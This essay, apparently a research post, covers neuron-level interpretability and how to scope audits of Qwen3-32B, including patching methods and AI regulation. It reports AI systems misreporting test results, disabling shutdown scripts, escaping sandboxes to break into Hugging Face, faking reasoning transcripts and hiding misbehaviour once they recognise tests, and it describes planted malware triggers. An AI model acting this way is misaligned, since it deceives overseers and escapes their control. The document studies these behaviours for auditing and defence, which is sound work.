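Several groups returned to neurons in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. This removed one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder, but it left open whether people could understand the neurons.

In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they can. He had helped find the example that introduced researchers to superposition, in which an image model appeared to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements,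 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

For language models, his figures are about neuron poles. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can have a positive or a negative activation, and the two signs may have different jobs, so each neuron has two poles and the model has 3,276,800. Cammarata's estimates from preliminary audits come to these numbers:

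| Jobs | Share of poles | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% | about 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | about 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% | about 65,000 to 131,000 |

In 2023, by contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the change since then to better tools and more modern models.

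The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron began in training as a detector for the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and then covered "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job with an offshoot. He calls the pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most neurons that look polysemantic. Another neuron is strongly active on texts about the *Titanic* and weakly active on texts about other voyages and steam engines. Under a strict definition that includes weak activations, it could have several jobs. Cammarata himself advises against relying too heavily on the 90% figure.

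The poles that nobody understands may matter more to an auditor than the 90%. Missing them would do limited harm if they were a random selection, but a mechanism for an unusual behaviour might look incoherent in ordinary text because ordinary text seldom triggers it. Such a mechanism could be among the 65,000 to 131,000 poles that nobody understands, or it could be a secondary function of a pole whose main function looks harmless.

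In a companion paper, Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the highest 3% and lowest 3% of its activations, so they concentrated on describing those.

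Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on the neurons and write a description of each. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then put back activations predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

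The 73% is the more impressive result, because vague descriptions would probably fail that test. The detection test is rather easy because it uses random text. The description "cars" would pass it for a neuron that is active only on Volvos, since few random passages mention cars of any make. An auditor relying on that description would wrongly expect the neuron to be active on Fords. However, the 73% applies to strong activations, where descriptions work best, and Tigges and colleagues found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

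*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, provides further support by studying what neurons add to the running vector. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can be active on unrelated texts and still make the same contribution to all of them. For example, one neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool named John the Ripper. Facts did depend on many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

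### Objections

Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of attention, and MIT Technology Review asked other researchers about it. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

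Potts spoke before the companion paper came out in November. Given that paper's tests, "hunch" is too harsh a word for the claim that neurons have short descriptions. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right if they measure different things. Someone could name the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how the model writes a working program, or why it refuses one request and grants another.

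A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questioned the claim that models use few neurons at a time. The 92.2% figure came from one model and left out its shared expert, a block of neurons that every token passes through. Counting that block, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

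| Family | Sizes (connections) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. From these figures, it seems plausible that Qwen3-32B needs a fifth of its neurons, or about 330,000, for every token it reads or writes. A person could not follow an explanation of a single token if it had 330,000 parts, even if each part were clear.

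The study's result does not contradict the finding that neurons are readable, because the study counted neurons and did not try to interpret them. The group plans to test the 90% claim separately. The group also found that expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because each model sorts tokens before sending them to the experts. It has not yet checked the model that Goodfire used.

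Another doubt is whether the results apply to the most capable models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that outsiders cannot tell for commercial models with unpublished designs, although some of the results probably do apply. This matters less for Qwen3-32B, whose design is public and which Cammarata examined directly.

On the present evidence, I would not expect an auditor of Qwen3-32B to do better by starting anywhere other than the neurons.

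Neurons are already part of the model, so an auditor can list all of them without training anything. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

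### The price of describing every neuron

The research organisation Transluce published a price for automated descriptions in 2024. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering both signs of each. The procedure had three steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of web pages and chats, and keep the passages on which each neuron had its highest and lowest activations.
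2. Give 10 to 20 of these passages to a language model and have it write 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Have another model predict the neuron's activations from each candidate, and keep the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

The third step matters because many candidate descriptions sound reasonable but are wrong. For one neuron, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, while a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

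Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, or about $0.046 per neuron. At that price, the bill for Qwen3-32B is

1,638,400 × $0.046 ≈ $75,000

The price does not include running the model to collect the passages. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 19 days to process 10 billion tokens, which adds little to the total price. A human expert in the same study needed 3.6 minutes to describe one sign of one neuron. At that rate, describing both signs of every neuron in Qwen3-32B would take the expert about 109 years at 1,800 working hours a year.

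The cheap descriptions scored slightly better than the expert's, averaging 0.61 against 0.55, but neither score is very good. At a correlation of 0.61, a description accounts for about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The test also used mostly passages that made the neuron unusually active. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

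More careful methods cost more. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to sort a neuron's possible meanings into groups, describe them, and revise the descriptions against the neuron's real activations. Goodfire's agents also run experiments. Even at a dollar per neuron, describing every neuron in Qwen3-32B would cost $1.6 million. A large developer or a government could pay that, so describing every neuron is now feasible, although examining every connection is not.

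### What a complete list leaves out

At 20 words for each pole, the list would be about 66 million words long. An AI system can search it, but the auditor still has to decide what to search for, and the entries may omit the important part. For example, Transluce's description of the "John" neuron covered the texts that activate it but did not mention that it adds "John".

Even if the descriptions included each neuron's effect, they would still cover neurons one at a time, whereas behaviour comes from neurons acting on each other. Suppose somebody has trained Qwen3-32B to write malware whenever the prompt contains a date in 2031. The list might describe one neuron as "dates in the 2030s", another as "requests for malicious code" and a third as "the start of a refusal". All three descriptions would be correct, and a model without the hidden behaviour could have the same three neurons. The hidden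 behaviour occurs because the first neuron suppresses the third when the second is active, and no entry in the list describes that interaction.

An auditor could also examine the interactions between neurons. Multiplying the list that one neuron writes by each of the lists that a later neuron reads, entry by entry, and summing the products gives a rough measure of the first neuron's direct effect on the second. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers. A single chip could do the arithmetic for all of them in about a minute, but it would produce more than 2 trillion numbers, about 80 times as many as the model has connections. Many of these would be for pairs that are never active together.

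Even this table would leave out the attention heads. In the example, the date and the request are at different positions in the prompt, so only a head can carry information from one to the other, and how much it carries depends on the text. The auditor therefore has to study interactions on particular prompts. This is much easier for a narrow behaviour, which may depend on a circuit of only about 100 neurons.

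## Setting the scope of an audit from the risks

An auditor who plans to study one narrow behaviour has to decide which one. The usual starting point is a harm that somebody fears, such as a company losing money because an AI agent gave a false account of its own work. Nothing inside Qwen3-32B carries a label for that harm, so the auditor has to turn it into a claim about the network that an experiment could contradict:

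1. Name the harm, including who would suffer it.
2. Describe the behaviour that would cause it, precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it happened.
3. State what would be true inside the network if the model had the flaw.
4. Decide, before looking, which results would support that claim and which would count against it.

### An agent that misreports its own work

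Suppose a company wants to use Qwen3-32B as a coding agent, giving it tools to edit files and run commands. The agent repairs a payroll program, runs the tests and writes a summary for a manager. The company fears that the manager will install a broken program and staff will get the wrong pay. The behaviour that could cause this harm is the agent writing "all tests passed" when some tests failed.

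An auditor can count such false summaries by comparing them with the test logs, without looking inside the model. But the count doesn't explain them, and there are at least three possible explanations:

- The software around the model cut the log short, so the failures never reached the model.
- The whole log reached the model, but the model misread it.
- The model registered the failures and wrote "passed" anyway.

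If the log was cut short, the company should fix its software. If the model misreads logs, a separate program could check them. If the model detects failures but reports success, the company has reason to distrust the agent's other reports, including those nobody can check against a log. If the company would do the same thing in all three cases, the auditor should probably spend the time on something else.

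Checking for a shortened log only requires reading the exact text that the model received, but this is easy to neglect. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors mostly examine either the model alone or the finished application as a black box, and so miss how the components affect each other. In one of their examples, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the situation a crisis, and the language model writes a reply to fit the label. The employee's remark ends up in a formal report, though an audit of the language model alone might find nothing wrong with the model.

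The audit scope should therefore state which prompts, filters, tools and databases it includes. Access to the weights doesn't reveal these. Someone who has downloaded Qwen3-32B can inspect any of its weights and still know nothing about a filter the company has put in front of it.

The internal claim has to distinguish misreading a log from misreporting it. It could be that when Qwen3-32B begins a false summary, its activations distinguish a failed test run from a successful one, and some part that it does not need for reading logs pushes the summary towards "passed". To test this, the auditor can prepare pairs of logs that differ only in the result and compare the activations at the point where the summary begins. If the model has misread the log, the activations should look much as they do after a successful run. The auditor can then ablate the suspected part. If the claim is right, the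 summaries should become accurate, and the model should answer plain questions about logs as well as before.

Comparing activations gives weaker evidence than the ablation, because the network may have copied the word "failed" from the log without using it to write the summary.

The choice of example transcripts matters as well. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a test made of them but fail on strategic deception. The auditor of the coding agent therefore needs transcripts in which the agent's summary is false but its written reasoning looks innocent.

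### When the written record is enough

Before running any of these experiments, the auditor should try ones that take less work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where reading the model's written reasoning was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving maths problems through a command line. A message warned it that if it moved on to the next problem, it would be shut down before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

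This looked like a model protecting itself, but after reading its reasoning, the researchers hypothesised that it had two conflicting instructions and sometimes prioritised the maths. To test this, they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then complied every time, so they stopped without examining any activations. The same explanation may not fit other models, since in follow-up work by another group, Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the clarification.

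Written reasoning is less reliable for checking whether a model misreports, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the report. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning.

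The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. METR found successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small-scale, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

According to Henry, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's 51-page one. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. An auditor who expects to investigate incidents should therefore arrange in advance for the developer to keep a runnable copy of every model it has used, including research models.

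According to OpenAI's report, the company's current monitor, which reads written reasoning, would have alerted the security team to the break-in more than a day earlier if it had been running. Internal examination may therefore not have been needed to catch the break-in. Internal evidence would have been more useful afterwards, for finding out why the agents acted as they did.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

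### Three harms as internal claims

The same four steps work for other harms, but the internal evidence is worth more for some than for others.

| Feared harm | Behaviour | Claim about the inside | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a secret phrase to get working malware | The model refuses requests for malware unless they contain the phrase | Some part responds to the phrase and suppresses the refusal | Ablating that part restores the refusal |
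| A company acts on an agent's false report | The agent reports success after a failure | The activations carry the failure, and another part pushes the report towards success | Ablating that part makes the report accurate |
| Some customers get worse financial advice | The advice changes with the customer's name | The network infers a group from the name and uses it to choose the advice | Replacing the activations that encode the group changes the advice |

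To test for biased advice, the auditor can change the names in a few thousand requests and compare the answers. This would answer most of a regulator's questions, and a claim about the network's internals would mainly help with the repair. Output tests are nearly useless for detecting the secret phrase unless the auditor happens to try it. Searching the network's internals is also hard, because the part that responds to the phrase may be inactive on every prompt the auditor uses.

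### Ranking the risks

Few audits have enough hours for every harm on the list. One way to choose is to estimate how much harm an examination would prevent per hour:

score = severity × chance that the flaw exists × chance that the examination finds it and changes a decision ÷ hours

Severity can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for all the harms. The chance of finding the flaw assumes that the flaw exists. It should include only what the internal examination adds to cheaper tests, and it should be low if nobody would act on the finding. Here are invented figures for the three harms:

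| Flaw | Severity | Chance it exists | Chance of finding it and changing a decision | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 100 | 1% | 30% | 200 | 0.0015 |
| Misreporting agent | 30 | 20% | 40% | 100 | 0.024 |
| Biased advice | 5 | 50% | 10% | 50 | 0.005 |

On these figures, the auditor should start with the misreporting agent, whose score is 16 times that of the planted trigger. Biased advice is the least severe of the three risks, but it comes second because it is fairly likely and quick to examine.

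Suppose another auditor thinks a planted trigger could let an attacker shut down hospitals, and gives it a severity of 10,000. Its score rises to 0.15, more than six times that of the misreporting agent, and the order of work changes completely, even though the model and the methods are the same.

The two scores are equal when the planted trigger's severity is 1,600. The team therefore only has to decide whether a planted trigger would be more than about 53 times as bad as a misreporting agent, not agree on an exact figure. That is still a judgement, but people can debate it more usefully than whether the right number is 100 or 10,000. A sensible auditor would publish the severity figures and the point at which the ranking changes, and let the people who bear the risk choose the figures.

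Errors in the probabilities matter less here. If the chance of a planted trigger were 10% instead of 1%, its score would be 0.015, still below that of the misreporting agent. The chance would have to reach 16% for the order to change. Auditors can also check some of the probabilities. For example, they can estimate the chance of finding a trigger by trying their method on models with planted triggers.

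The rule has some weaknesses. It assumes that half the hours bring half the benefit, but an auditor with only 150 hours might get nothing from an unfinished 200-hour search for a trigger. That auditor would then do better to finish the other two examinations, even if the trigger had the highest score. The rule also assigns no value to a clean result, which may be what a developer needs before releasing a model.

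The estimate of hours is likely to be wrong too, because nobody knows in advance how long a behaviour will take to explain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a line of exploratory research is working. An auditor could similarly recalculate the scores after a fixed number of hours. If the auditor has spent half the planned time on the misreporting agent without finding a promising part of the network, the chance of success is probably below 40%.

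### What laws and proposals require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society as a whole. The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter is the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

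That chapter matters only to a small number of developers, according to the European Commission. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model belongs to the group the chapter covers if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training Qwen3-32B took about 7.08 × 10^24 operations by the earlier estimate, which is below that threshold.

The chapter has several provisions that affect the scope of an audit:

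- Methods: the measures that developers take will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, according to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers have to evaluate models throughout their life, not only before release.
- Outside review: independent evaluators must test the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists two exemptions. The developer can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.
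- Reporting: before release, the developer must submit a report covering the risks, the model's behaviour, the safety measures and the external evaluations, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.
- Access: outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They add that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

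The exemption for similar models is awkward for an internal audit because similarity is judged partly on benchmark results, and two models with the same results can work differently inside. A copy of Qwen3-32B with a planted trigger would probably score the same as the original on every public benchmark.

The chapter also applies only to models, not to the systems companies build with them. A shortened log or a badly designed filter could therefore be outside the scope of an evaluation that followed the chapter closely.

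California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 14 times as many as were used to train Qwen3-32B. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their approach to using outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to hire any.

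The California law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. These include cases where a model, outside a test, uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Whether an incident qualifies could depend on whether the model misread something or misreported it, but the law doesn't require developers to examine activations to determine which happened.

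State laws of this kind may not last. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he was unsure whether passing it was better than passing nothing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a non-binding proposal, describes a more demanding system in which independent auditors would assess the safety and security practices of whole companies, not just individual models. It sets out several levels of assurance, so readers can tell a light check from a thorough one, and calls for deep, secure and timely access to information. It also considers alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

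None of these laws and proposals includes a general requirement to examine a model's weights or activations. The EU Code comes closest, because its standard changes with the state of the art. If internal methods clearly became the best way to detect some systemic risk, a developer that relied only on output tests would find it harder to argue that it had met the standard. At present, a developer can reasonably say that the methods are immature.

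### What financial auditors leave out

Financial auditors also have too much to check, and they have a long-established way of deciding what they can ignore. Under International Standard on Auditing 320, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of profit before tax, which is $500,000 for a company with a profit of $10 million. The auditor then works to a lower figure, perhaps $350,000, because several small errors can add up to a material one. Auditors often check larger items individually and sample the rest.

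A model auditor can't copy the financial auditor's threshold, because the importance of a part of a network has no unit like the dollar. A rule that ignored every neuron whose ablation raises the model's average loss by less than 0.01% would miss a neuron that responds only to a secret phrase. Financial auditors face a similar problem, since even a payment as small as $5,000 may be material if it is a bribe.

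The definition itself carries over better. Like the ranking rule, it makes importance depend on the decisions of the people who use the audit. A hospital deciding whether to use Qwen3-32B for patient letters and a regulator deciding whether to restrict its sale would change their minds over different findings, so the auditor has to know who the audit is for.

### The dispute over known risks

Starting from feared harms has also become more popular in research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete reverse engineering. In December 2025 it announced that it had switched to problems that bear directly on safety, and to measuring progress on concrete tasks.

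Google DeepMind gave several reasons. The team was disappointed with progress towards full explanations, including progress in its own work. Most existing methods struggled with large models that act as agents and write long chains of reasoning. Networks also partly compensate for ablated parts, which makes ablation results hard to interpret.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of its safety tests, which turned out to be because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations linked to this recognition, using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, but it was enough to show that the original result was misleading. (The pattern might also have contained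 something about misbehaviour itself, which would make the 8% harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's team doubts this but thinks researchers should check for it.)

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described its research as laying a foundation for the field, above all by resolving superposition. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it has kept some basic research. Investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the team is now also trying to detect misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning.

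This announcement came after the 2026 findings that most neurons are fairly easy to describe. Evidently those findings weren't enough to make full reverse engineering Anthropic's main goal again, though they might have seemed a good reason to return to it.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives his personal opinion in favor of the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. With a proper debugger, a programmer can suddenly notice many wrong assumptions they had made unknowingly. Gao also expects that people who know why a safety method works will be better able to predict when it will fail, which matters if future AI systems are very different from current ones.

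Gao's point about hidden assumptions applies to audits, though he isn't writing about them. A scope built from a list of feared harms includes only the harms that somebody has thought of. The ranking rule can't correct this, because a risk that isn't on the list never gets a score.

He also thinks full understanding is becoming more realistic. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain a simple language task, and their explanation left out the neurons. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. Each head in the 2022 circuit produced 64 numbers, and a channel is one such number. However, they trained their models from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that they could extend the method to existing models, but he admits that every current method scores zero on the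 strictest tests of understanding.

Someone who replied to Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is possible. They argued that to be certain of an explanation, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which would require knowing nearly everything about the network. This is a strong argument against certainty but a weaker one against Gao's practical claim, because a debugger is useful even to programmers who don't understand every line of their program.

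Critics of the newer approach have other worries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparing internal methods with low-effort output tests favours whichever methods beat those tests, whether or not they produce understanding. Another commenter on Gao's post warns that developers who use a detector's results to improve their models reward those models for hiding what it detects. Auditors should take that warning seriously when a developer has already trained against the detector they plan to use.

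The two sides are closer than this may suggest, and they disagree mostly about how researchers should spend the next few years. Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not want it to stop. A review page, *Reverse engineering*, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. Whichever side is right, an auditor with a few hundred hours can't reverse-engineer Qwen3-32B, and most of that time is better spent on the named risks.

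Gao's argument is still a good reason to reserve some hours. The Google DeepMind team found that a purpose-built set of examples usually works better than a sparse autoencoder for a named risk, but it considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. An auditor could use the reserved hours to search with autoencoders and to examine randomly chosen parts and inputs. There is no good evidence yet on how large the reserve should be. The three examinations in the ranking would take 350 hours, so reserving another 10% would add 35 hours.

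## Finding the parts that produce a known behaviour

An auditor who decides to examine the misreporting agent has to find out which heads and neurons in Qwen3-32B push its summaries towards "all tests passed". Researchers have a common procedure for this kind of search, which they have mostly used on simpler behaviours. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew its outline from several earlier studies. With a cheap ranking and some final checks added, it has five steps:

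1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in what matters for the behaviour.
2. Choose a number that measures the behaviour.
3. Rank the parts of the network by an estimate of their effect on that number.
4. Test the parts at the top of the ranking by intervening on them.
5. Check that the parts found are enough to produce the behaviour, and that nothing important is missing.

For the coding agent, a pair might be the same failed log with and without a sentence saying that the manager needs the program today, if adding it turns an honest summary into a false one. The measure could be the network's pre-softmax score for "passed" minus its score for "failed" at the point where the summary gives the result. Behaviours that can't be captured by one token, such as flattering a user over a long conversation, are much harder to measure this way.

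### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

A well-studied example is a sentence that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used to examine GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Changing one name gives a contrasting prompt:

- Prompt A: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Prompt B: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

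The model should continue prompt A with "Mary" and prompt B with "John". If each word and the comma is one token, both prompts have 14 tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The measure, M, is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences like prompt A, GPT-2 small had an average M of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher score in 99.3% of them.

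Activation patching tests one part of the network as follows:

1. Run the model on prompt B and store the activations.
2. Run it on prompt A and record M.
3. Run it on prompt A again, but replace the chosen part's activation with the stored one from prompt B. Let the later layers compute their results as usual.
4. Subtract the first M from the second.

Suppose M is 3.5 on prompt A and falls to 1.5 when we replace one head's activation with its activation from prompt B. The head's effect is −2.0, so it carries information about who is giving the drink, and later parts use that information. If M stays at 3.5, either the head does the same thing on both prompts or its contribution doesn't affect M here.

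*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations, because patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. Ablating a head by setting its output to zero also removes everything else the head contributes, such as the information that the next word should be a name.

Patching a part from prompt B into prompt A tests whether that part is necessary for producing "Mary", while patching it from A into B tests whether that part is enough to restore "Mary". The results can differ if either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Patching one of them into prompt B could then restore "Mary", although replacing one of them in prompt A would change nothing.

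The same guide recommends measuring effects by differences in scores rather than in probabilities, because the effects of different parts roughly add up in the scores. Probabilities exaggerate effects near the point where the answer changes and hide them elsewhere.

### Estimating the effect of every part at once

Activation patching needs a separate run for each part. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient, which is the rate at which M changes as an activation changes. If a is a neuron's activation on prompt A and a′ is its activation on prompt B, then a straight-line approximation gives

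M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) × gradient of M at a

Subtracting M(a) from both sides gives the estimated effect of the patch:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × gradient of M at a

For example, if the activation is 2.0 on prompt A and 0.5 on prompt B, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. A head's output is a list of numbers, so the auditor multiplies each difference by its gradient and sums the products.

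The saving comes from the backward pass, a calculation that training also uses, which finds the gradients for all the activations together. As Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, explain, attribution patching takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many parts there are. A backward pass costs about as much as two ordinary runs, so the total is equivalent to about four. For one pair of 14-token prompts and Qwen3-32B, the comparison is:

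| Parts to test | Runs with activation patching | Cost of attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 4,096 | about 4 runs |
| Heads, with each position separate | 57,344 | about 4 runs |
| Neurons | 1,638,400 | about 4 runs |
| Neurons, with each position separate | 22,937,600 | about 4 runs |

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both methods on three layers of Qwen3-32B, using four graphics processors. On sentences about who gave what to whom, attribution patching took about 0.9 seconds per layer, and activation patching took about 0.02 seconds per neuron. At those speeds, testing every neuron in the model on one pair of prompts would take about a minute with attribution patching and about nine and a half hours with activation patching. For 100 pairs, it would take about an hour and a half with attribution patching and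 about 40 days with activation patching.

An auditor can therefore estimate the effects of all the neurons and then test the top 1,000 exactly, which takes about another 21 seconds per pair. The exact tests rule out neurons that the estimate ranked too high, but they miss any important neurons that it ranked below the top 1,000.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

A part can rank too low because the gradient is close to zero at the activations where it is measured. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and one scores 10 higher than the other. Softmax gives the higher-scoring position 99.995% of the attention, and the slope of the curve there is only about 0.000045. If a patch removes the whole difference between the scores, the estimated drop in that position's share of the attention is 10 × 0.000045, or 0.00045. The real drop is from 0.99995 to 0.5, about 1,100 times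 as large.

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys for this reason. They fix this by recomputing the attention shares exactly and using the straight-line approximation only for the rest of the network. This adds less computation than two ordinary runs.

A neuron's effects can also cancel. It might raise M directly but lower it through a later layer. If the two effects are nearly equal, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, leaving out that layer's contribution each time, and average the sizes of the results. Qwen3-32B would need 64 more backward passes, which is still far less computation than 1.6 million runs. They also patch random groups of the remaining parts to look for any that the ranking missed.

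In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the size of these errors. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head that helps detect repeated names was 7th in the exact ranking but 27th in the estimated one, so an auditor who tested only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

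Their correction adds a term for the curve's bend:

½ × (a′ − a)² × the rate at which the gradient changes

In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction cut the error on the task with names from 19.8% to 8.4%, and dividing the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. The correction helped much less with recalling facts, where even five steps reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. In one small model, it more than doubled the error until the researchers used smaller steps.

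The estimates for neurons in Qwen3-32B look more accurate. On the task with names, Zhang and colleagues found that the errors for all the neurons in a layer added up to less than 2% of the true effects, without correction. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers every neuron in a layer instead of the five most important parts. But changing one neuron usually disturbs the network less than changing a whole head, so a straight line probably fits its effect better.

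Zhang and colleagues reduced the remaining error by testing 256 neurons per layer exactly, about 1% of the total. They spread 64 of these tests across the ranking and used the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. They then used the median error among the 64 to correct the estimate for every untested neuron. On Qwen3-32B, this reduced the average error by 14 to 18% compared with spending the same time testing only the neurons with the largest estimates. In a smaller model, both approaches found the top ten neurons almost perfectly, so an auditor who wants only a shortlist would gain little from the correction.

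### Pruning the links between parts

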